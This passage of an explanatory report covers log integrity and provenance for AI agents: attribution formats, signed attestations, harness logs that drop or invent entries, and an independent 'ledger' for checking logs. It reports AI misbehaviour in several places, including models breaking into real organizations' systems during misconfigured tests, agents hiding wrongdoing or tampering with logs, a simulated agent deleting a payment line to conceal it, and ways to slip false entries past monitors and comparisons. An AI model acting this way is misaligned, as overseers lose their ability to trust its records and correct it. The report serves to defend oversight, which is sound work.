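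Projects usually reserve the list for changes that don't affect how the program works. *git-blame-ignore-revs*, the list for the 3D graphics program Blender, allows automated changes only if they are strictly "no functional change". An altered log line would pass that test, because no program depends on it. A project that keeps records in Git therefore also needs a rule against listing any commit that changed a record. The list needs protection from agents too. GitHub applies it to the blame view on its website, so an agent could hide its own commit from everyone using that view by adding it to the list.

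In these cases Git still has the true history. The forum software Discourse had a more serious fault, which wrote the wrong author into the history. In May 2026, a user, Moin (2026), removed a tag from a topic with the bulk editing tool. Discourse merged the change into the topic's latest revision, which was almost a year old, when it should have added a new one. When somebody else had made that earlier revision, the history showed that person removing the tag.

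The developers committed a fix on 2 July. They explained that bulk changes to tags and categories had skipped the step that creates a revision. Every bulk change now creates its own revision under the name of the person who made it. The fix also removed a setting that could bring the fault back. Its description doesn't mention repairing existing histories, so edits from before July may still have the wrong name and date.

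People made the bulk changes in that case, but agent_trace, the document store described earlier, has a similar fault. Its replace command records an agent's edits as the user's. The command does save the old and new text of each replacement, which would help someone investigate.

### Marking the lines an agent wrote

When an agent works under a person's account, `git blame` shows only the person. Several formats and tools now record the agent's contribution. Agent Trace (separate from the document store of the same name) is an open specification that the company behind Cursor published in January 2026. Git AI, now part of OpenAI, and agentdiff are working tools.

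| Format | What it records | Where the data are |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Trace | Line ranges and, optionally, whether a human, an AI or both wrote them, the model, the conversation, the commit and a hash of the lines | Each tool decides |
| Git AI | Line ranges for each agent session, and details such as the agent and model | A note attached to the commit |
| agentdiff | Agent, model, part of the prompt and line ranges, with a digital signature | The project's Git repository |

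These formats are less useful for bulk edits than for ordinary coding. With Agent Trace, readers use blame to find the last commit that changed a line, then look up the trace for that commit. After a mass change, this identifies the agent that made the replacement but not who wrote the original line. Agents often make bulk edits with a script, and Agent Trace leaves each tool to detect what the script changed, suggesting a comparison of the files before and after. A valid trace can also omit the commit, even though its line numbers make sense only for one version of the file.

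Git AI's notes are separate from the commits they describe, so someone can change a note without changing the commit's hash. According to con/serve's *Git AI*, users also have to configure Git to send the notes when they upload a project. Otherwise, the uploaded copy may have the code but not the record of who wrote it. Because Git AI attaches its notes to commits, it does not cover log files that Git ignores.

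### Signed statements about software

An attestation is a signed statement about a file. The in-toto project defines a general format for attestations, and SLSA ("Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts"), a set of security guidelines, recommends what an attestation about how a program was built should contain. VirtusLab's *Build Provenance and Attestations* explains that such an attestation ties the program's hash to claims about its source code, inputs, settings and the service that built it. VirtusLab stresses that each field is only a claim until there is evidence for it.

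Much of the evidence for where an item came from is who signed it. Under SLSA, people carefully examine a small number of build services, and software then checks that each program has a valid signature from one of them. SLSA advises against relying on access rules alone, because organizations find it almost impossible to get them right and keep them right.

For run 21, a build attestation could show which version of the source code the training program came from, but not the learning rate, which Ines chose later. To record the learning rate too, the group could have the service that starts its training runs sign a similar statement about each run.

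| Evidence about run 21 | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment tracker | The settings and loss that the program reported | Whether anyone edited the tracker's data later |
| Build attestation | The source code behind the training program | The settings of the run |
| Signed statement about the run | The settings, data and program that went in, and the result that came out | Whether the program calculated the loss correctly |

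### When agents do the research

If an agent chose the learning rate, a complete chain also has to include that decision. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends W3C's model to cover this. It records a call to a model as an activity, and the prompt and response as entities linked to the rest of the work. The researchers applied the design to a metal 3D-printing project at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, where an agent chooses the settings for each layer and each choice influences the next. If a layer goes wrong, a user can trace the fault to an earlier decision and the prompt behind it. The trial was preliminary and did not measure how often this succeeds. *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (2026) argues for recording the decisions of simpler AI models too, even though they have no prompts to save.

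The survey of research systems concludes that agents seldom expose enough provenance when the choice is theirs. In *Scientist World* (2026), the surrounding system makes a Git commit after every turn, so the record doesn't depend on the agent. The system also keeps each attempt as a separate project, including the attempts that made a method worse. *TRACE* (2026) focuses on the researcher's role, with software that links their instructions to the agent's code, the resulting table, the checks and the decision to accept the work. *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026) also asks for a "supervision log" that explains what the researcher did independently of the AI, and warns that researchers have to plan for this level of detail when they conceive a project.

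The best evidence that such records help comes from Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*. They built a research system that preserves the links between sources, code, experiments and conclusions, and compared it with three others. For each claim, they checked whether the saved records supported it, contradicted it or were inconclusive. The records were inconclusive in 7.2% of the checks for their own system and in 41.8% to 58.6% for the others.

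A missing record did not usually mean that the claim was false. The researchers had an AI model search more widely for evidence on the 172 open cases from the other three systems. It found support for 113 and a mismatch in 34, and 25 remained open, so about one in five of these cases involved a real error. These figures are rough because the researchers were evaluating their own system and human reviewers changed 6 of the 20 labels they checked.

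### A copied number with no source

Suppose the project's README contains the sentence "alder reaches a loss of 2.10", which someone copied from a slide without a run number. An agent adding sources to the document searches the logs, finds 2.10 in the entry for run 21, and adds "source: run 21". That may be right, but another run could have had the same loss, or the slide could have given an average. The agent guessed the source from a matching number, but its note looks like a record of where the number came from.

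This case fits Wang and colleagues' category for claims that the records leave open. The README should say "source unknown, matches run 21" and give the date of the match and the name of whoever made it. W3C's model supports this, because a set of provenance statements can have its own provenance, including who made the statements and when. Until someone adds such a note, the sentence's wording is the only clue to its origin. If a bulk edit changes "alder" to "birch", it removes the word a reader would need to search for in the old logs.

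### Provenance in files the agent can edit

The group could keep numbers from being separated from their source by putting the provenance at the top of each result file, for example "run 21, alder, learning rate 3e-4, settings c41d". Anyone who copies the file also copies the provenance. But a find-and-replace that changes the log changes this header too. Both then show 1e-4, and a reader who compares them will take the agreement as confirmation.

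Luo warns that someone who controls both the data and all the records about them can create a false but entirely consistent history. An agent's script can do this by accident, just as it can rebuild a hash chain. *TRACE*'s software is vulnerable to this because it stores its records with the project as plain files, which are easy to read and share.

The group can still keep the header if a second copy of the provenance is stored where the agent can't write. The service that starts the training runs could save that copy when each run ends. A nightly script could then compare the two and detect, for example, a header changed from 3e-4 to 1e-4.

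## Whether oversight records can be trusted

People use run logs and test transcripts to judge whether an AI system is safe, and these records can suffer the same damage as experimental results. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reported that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three real organizations during security tests. The tests should have had no internet access, but they were misconfigured. Anthropic found the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts.

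That search missed a fourth incident. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company had relied on an agent to search, and the agent missed a set of transcripts of runs with internet access. Anthropic found the set in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, selected 9.2 million for Claude to review. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

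The conclusion that there were only four incidents depends on the transcripts being complete. The initial scan set aside about 98% of them because they contained no sign of internet access. A fifth incident could have been among those if someone had earlier replaced every web address in its transcript with a placeholder, for instance to remove private data, or if the harness had left out the relevant tool call. The search would also have missed any transcript that nobody saved. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that any of this happened, but reading more transcripts can't rule it out. Comparing the transcripts with a separate list of test runs, such as the computing cluster's record of jobs, would be a better way to find missing ones.

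Anthropic also says, again based on the transcripts, that Claude never tried to conceal evidence of its actions. The company agreed to give METR access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation, but that access doesn't provide an independent record of what happened.

### Logs with a single writer

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines whether someone who was not present at a run can check its log. It covers 16 harnesses and similar frameworks with public source code, including Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenHands. In all 16, only the harness writes the record. Thirteen keep nothing that an outsider could check, and the other three keep an append-only log that the harness itself writes. A language model did this audit. A model from another company agreed on 15 of the 16 verdicts and also found no harness with an outside record.

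A hash chain cannot detect log entries that were false when they were written. Dai and colleagues added one to the log of a harness called aider, then made aider write false logs as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a statement, which the model never made, that every test had passed. The chain verified on all 28 runs because nobody had changed the logs after aider wrote them.

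Logs can also be incomplete when nobody has tampered with them. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call at a time. If a model's reply contains several calls, or a call with an argument SWE-agent doesn't accept, the program rejects the reply, asks the model to try again, and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues ran the unmodified program 28 times with GPT-5.5, and 19 of the logs lacked at least one tool call. Of the model's 412 calls, 37 (9%) were missing.

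Refused calls change no files, but they show what the model tried to do. A supervisor would want to know if one of three calls in a reply had been a command to delete old logs, and SWE-agent's log would have no trace of it. Such gaps were much rarer in other harnesses. Of 365 unaltered logs the researchers checked, 33 would have misled a reader, and 31 of those came from SWE-agent.

### What readers notice

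Dai and colleagues also tested how much a careful reader can learn from a log. They ran five harnesses on 14 programming tasks and gave three AI models the logs, the output of the failing test and the final code changes. The models correctly named the fault in 74% to 91% of runs, and in at most 17% when they saw only the final code.

Readers were much worse at noticing that a log was wrong. The researchers copied 115 logs and altered each copy by removing, rewriting or inventing one entry. They refined the changes until a strong model that saw both versions side by side could not reliably pick out the altered one. The readers then saw one version at a time.

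| Reader | Altered logs flagged | Unaltered logs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |

Claude Sonnet 5 was the best at telling altered logs from unaltered ones, but it still missed half of the altered logs. Even its low rate of false alarms would be a problem in practice. If a company reviewed 10,000 logs, of which 100 had an altered entry, a reader with Claude Sonnet 5's rates would flag 49 of those and about 495 of the others, so roughly nine in ten warnings would be false.

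The human readers did worst on rewritten entries, noticing 7 of 28. A bulk edit that changes a value in a log produces a rewritten entry.

The models also overestimated the evidence for their answers. Dai and colleagues asked them to quote the passages they relied on and to label each one as corroborated or not. A passage counted as corroborated if it came from something other than the agent's own words, such as tool output. The share of quotations that the models labeled as corroborated was 18 to 55 percentage points higher than the share the researchers' check supported.

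Anthropic found a similar weakness in its own monitoring. In the most serious of the four incidents, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly stated in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. One of Anthropic's monitors, a model that reads transcripts, flagged only about 1% of the actions in that incident when Anthropic later tested it, but about 50% when the reasoning was removed. Removing the reasoning would not always help, though, because in another of the incidents the monitor would probably have raised no alarm if the model had not written that it was causing harm.

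### Comparing two accounts of a run

As a remedy, Dai and colleagues propose that separate programs keep a second record, which they call the ledger. Every harness has to exchange messages with a model and act on a computer, so they recorded what happened at both points. One program copied every request and reply. Another logged each process that started, each file that changed and, in later tests, each process's exit code, a number that shows whether it succeeded.

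A script then splits the harness's log into small units, such as one tool call or one tool's output, and compares them with the ledger. If a unit is only in the ledger, the harness left it out of the log. If a unit is only in the log, somebody changed or invented it.

Suppose the research group's agent makes the learning-rate edit and the harness writes a faulty log.

| Ledger | Harness's log | Result |
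|---|---|---|
| Search for "3e-4" | Search for "3e-4" | Match |
| 40 matches | 40 matches | Match |
| Replace in "config" | Replace in "config" | Match |
| Replace in "runs" | No entry | Left out |
| "Changed 40 lines" | "Changed 4 lines" | Changed |
| No entry | "All tests pass" | Invented |

From the harness's log alone, this looks like a careful edit that left the old results untouched.

Some differences are harmless. For example, a harness may log a message that it never sends to the model. The researchers therefore wrote a short list of exemptions for most log formats, based on an entry's position or type rather than its wording.

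| Test | Alterations found | Unaltered logs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| aider writing false logs as it ran | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| DeepSeek V4 in five harnesses | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 |
| GPT-5.5 in three harnesses | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| GPT-5.5 in two more harnesses | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The tests with GPT-5.5 are the most convincing because the researchers fixed all their rules before the logs existed. In the DeepSeek test, they added some exemptions after reading the logs. Without these, the script would have wrongly flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered logs.

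The zeros for GPT-5.5 cover only changed and invented entries. The search for omissions reported missing entries in 15 of the 84 unaltered logs. All 15 came from SWE-agent, which really had dropped those tool calls. The rules were also strict enough to detect mismatches. When the researchers compared 199 unaltered logs with the ledger of a different task, the script flagged every one.

### What the comparison misses

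The script missed two alterations in the main GPT-5.5 test. In one of them, the researchers had changed "FAILED" to "PASSED" in the last test result of a run. The harness never sent that result back to the model, so the copied messages did not include it. The test program's exit code could have exposed the change, but the script did not compare exit codes.

Exit codes matter more if the harness gives the model false results too. Dai and colleagues built a version of one harness that changed failed tests to passes before either the model or the log received the results. The copied messages therefore contained the same false results as the log. A separate check of exit codes detected the false results in all 11 runs where they occurred and raised no false alarms in 14 ordinary runs.

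The researchers also gave a model the rules and asked it to add false log entries that would pass. All 65 attempts with new wording failed, but all 35 that reused a genuine sentence from the log succeeded. In a second round, a one-line repair blocked entries that reused genuine sentences, but it wrongly flagged 2 of 21 unaltered logs from one harness. The original rule had flagged none of them.

The harness's log and the ledger can match even when a statement recorded in both is false. Suppose the agent changes 36 log lines and then tells the user that it changed none. Both records contain that message, so comparing them reveals nothing wrong. Someone would have to check the ledger's list of changed files to see the contradiction. The AI readers did not name the fault more often when they were also given the ledger. The researchers did not test whether the ledger helped these readers spot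 alterations.

The evidence is also limited because the tasks lasted seven minutes at most and the researchers were testing their own design. Agents that work for days in large teams produce far more complicated logs.

### Why an agent's own log cannot prove compliance

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, makes a more general case for a second writer. Zhao argues that a company's claim, such as "a person approves every external email", can be checked only if it specifies the policy, the actions and dates it covers, the records that would settle it, who writes those records, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The verdict can be "supported", "contradicted" or "undecidable".

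Suppose the research group claims that a person approved every edit its agent made to the "runs" folder in March. Zhao's argument that the agent's own log cannot support such a claim runs as follows:

1. The agent and the team running it write the log, and they may leave out an action.
2. A verdict can depend only on the available records, so two possible histories that leave the same records must receive the same verdict.
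3. For every history in which the claim is true, there is another in which the agent also made an unapproved edit and left it out of the log. The log is identical in both.
4. "Supported" would be wrong in one of these histories and "contradicted" would be wrong in the other, so the only sound verdict is "undecidable".

| What the agent did | Agent's log | File server's log | Is the claim true? |
|---|---|---|---|
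| Made edits A and B, both approved | A, B | A, B | Yes |
| Made edits A and B, both approved, and edit C without approval | A, B | A, B, C | No |

The file server's log can reveal edits missing from the agent's log, provided that every edit has to go through that server and the people who run it are not on the agent's side. A signature or hash chain on the agent's log cannot reveal these omissions, because it covers only the entries that the agent's side wrote.

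The claim is easier to disprove than to support. The group can disprove it with one edit that definitely came from the agent and has no approval in a complete approval log, but needs evidence about every edit in March to support it.

Zhao also shows why a gap in the records should not automatically count as a violation. In an invented case, a mail server records four emails from an agent's account, but the agent's signed log lists only three. People can also use the account, so the extra email may not be the agent's. For another email, the agent's log names no approval, and the approval server's log for that hour has been lost. Zhao judges both emails "undecidable" and notes what the company should record next time. A third email was confirmed in the agent's own chat window, but the server's complete log contains no approval for it. This email contradicts the company's claim because the policy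 requires approval through the server.

### Whether the second writer is accurate and out of reach

Zhao's proof assumes that the second writer accurately records whatever passes through it, that the agent's side cannot alter that record, and that the agent's side never invents actions. Dai and colleagues showed that a harness can invent entries, so the last assumption does not always hold. When it fails, the agent's log is even weaker support for a claim, because it may contain inventions as well as omissions.

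The other assumptions take work to satisfy. In the first Hearsay experiments, the harness could read the login details for the ledger's database, so it could have added false rows, though none of the five harnesses did. For the GPT-5.5 runs, the researchers used separate database accounts and blocked every network route except the one through their recorder. No outside connection succeeded in any of the 84 main runs. An agent on a developer's laptop usually has no such restrictions.

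The recorder can also fail. One log containing 4.5 million null characters crashed both of the recorder's programs, and the researchers had to rebuild part of the ledger. If a recorder stops without warning, it leaves the kind of gap it was supposed to reveal. An outside record may also cover only some of the events, as with the payment records that PocketOS used to rebuild its bookings.

Whoever runs the sandbox could still rewrite the ledger. As a further check, Dai and colleagues retrieved the model provider's own copies of all 708 model calls in the main GPT-5.5 test, and every one was identical to the ledger's. For the two harnesses they added later, the provider returned copies of only 73% of the calls.

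When an AI developer investigates its own models, as Anthropic did, the provider's copy doesn't help because the provider and the operator are the same company. The developer could give an outside party a checkpoint for each day's transcripts, but this would not reveal a tool call that the harness never recorded.

### Accident and intent

An altered record may be the result of a mistake, a user's request or an agent's attempt to hide something. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic, describes a simulation that shows how hard these causes can be to tell apart. GPT-5.5 worked as an agent on the laptop of Marcus, a fictional founder who was closing down a company. A file of the company's assets included a $35,000 payment to Marcus, labeled as a consulting fee. Marcus said the line was outdated and came from a planning exercise, and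 he asked the agent to clean up the file. GPT-5.5 replaced the payment with a general reserve for closing costs.

Marcus later asked GPT-5.5 to rewrite board meeting minutes to imply that the board had approved the payment, but this time it refused.

Both documents contained historical records, but Marcus had described the payment as if it were live content that had gone out of date, whereas minutes are more obviously a record. The agent had reason to be suspicious of the first request because it had already seen an investor's question about the missing money and a lawyer's instruction not to send investors any figures without approval. But it never stated that it was helping to conceal fraud.

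Someone who later opens the asset file sees only a plausible reserve line. Several different events could have produced the same file.

| What happened | Evidence outside the file |
|---|---|
| A clean-up script matched too many lines | The command, and similar changes elsewhere |
| The user asked for the removal and gave a false reason | The user's messages |
| The agent removed the line on its own to hide something | No request for the change, and possibly a misleading final report |

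An older copy of the file would show that the payment had been there, but not why it disappeared. The run log might show why, if it is complete. If the harness left Marcus's message out of the log, a change he requested would look like the agent's own idea.

Even a complete log may not show what the agent intended. Lynch and colleagues look at what the model seemed to know, which alternatives it had, and what it wrote in its reasoning. They treat the reasoning with caution because it may not reflect the real cause of an action. They also compare similar runs. In one, GPT-5.5 recognized that the figure for investors was misleading and refused to send it, so it could notice the problem. These simulations were designed to find failures, so they don't show how often such failures happen in real work.

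Anthropic's investigation shows the same difficulty. In July the company said that its models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. In September it withdrew that explanation because it had relied too much on what the models said they believed. Its researchers had since restarted the models from various points in the transcripts, varied the evidence that the target was real, and observed what the models did next. Claude Mythos 5 mostly continued even when that evidence became clearer, and stopped only when it was unambiguous. This method needs an accurate transcript up to the point of the restart, so damage to a transcript can also prevent people from studying intent.

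AI agents sometimes deliberately conceal what they did. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes instances of the model hiding wrongdoing, and Greenblatt (2026) reports that agents tried to tamper with logs during a security incident involving OpenAI's models. But an altered line is weak evidence of concealment, because the accidents described earlier can produce the same text. An investigator should first establish which command changed the line and who asked for it.

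### What laws and guidance ask of logs

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically. According to Zhao, under a July 2026 amendment the requirement applies from 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Whether an agent counts as high-risk depends on its use, so many coding agents will probably fall outside the rule.

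The article doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim or who has to write them. A log that only the harness writes might therefore be acceptable, even if it has gaps like those in SWE-agent's log. More detailed standards on AI logging were pending in September 2026. An international one had reached its final draft, and a European one was awaiting approval.

In Singapore in 2026, scientists, companies and government institutes drew up an international consensus on AI safety research. It calls for logs from which authorized people can reconstruct and verify an agent's actions, both during a run and afterwards. It recommends that developers log inputs, tool calls and their parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning, including plans that the agent rejected. The organizations that use the agents should protect the logs and make them tamper-evident. In systems with several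 agents, whoever coordinates them should keep the records consistent.

This guidance has no legal force. SWE-agent's missing tool calls would count as a fault under it, but it gives no method for finding them. Its main safeguard, tamper evidence, does not reveal omissions, and it has no provision for a second writer whose record could be compared with the log.

A draft internet standard on agents' identities also requires tamper-evident logs. Zhao notes that its minimum list of log fields includes the action an agent requested but not details such as the recipient of an email. A log of a bulk edit that met only this minimum could show that the agent replaced text but not in which folder. Zhao recommends that standards require a named second writer to record every important kind of action, and a routine comparison of the two records.

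### The privacy and cost of a second record

The ledger that Dai and colleagues built needs extra storage equal to 1.08 times the size of the logs it checks. In practice it took up 2.78 times their size, because two harnesses rewrite their whole log at every step and the recorder saved each version. For the research group, which has 50 gigabytes of run logs a year, the ledger would add 54 gigabytes at best and 139 gigabytes with the current design. Passing messages through the recorder added about a millisecond to each model call. The main program has about 230 lines of code, and each log format needs another 15 to 26 lines of rules.

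Those costs are small. Maintenance will probably be a larger burden, because a new version of a harness can change its log format and cause false alarms until someone updates the rules. The group also has to run the recorder under a separate account and investigate the mismatches it finds.

Privacy is a stronger objection. A recorder that copies every message also copies source code, customers' details and any password that a program prints. Anyone who breaks into the ledger gets all of it, and a request to erase someone's data applies to two records. Employees may also object to a second system that stores everything they type to an agent.

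Zhao proposes recording only the fields needed to check a specific claim, and limiting who can read them and for how long. To check whether anyone edited "runs" without approval, the group needs the path, the time, the account and a hash of the new contents, but not the conversation. Exposing an invented statement in the agent's log would still require a copy of the messages.

The group could also store a hash of each message instead of its text. The comparison would still find missing and changed entries, though differences in spacing would cause false alarms.

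Deleting the full ledger after a month would also limit the exposure. If the group does the comparison at the end of each run, it will already have found what the harness left out. To detect later bulk edits to the run logs, the group would only need to keep a hash of each log, taken on the day the log passed the comparison.
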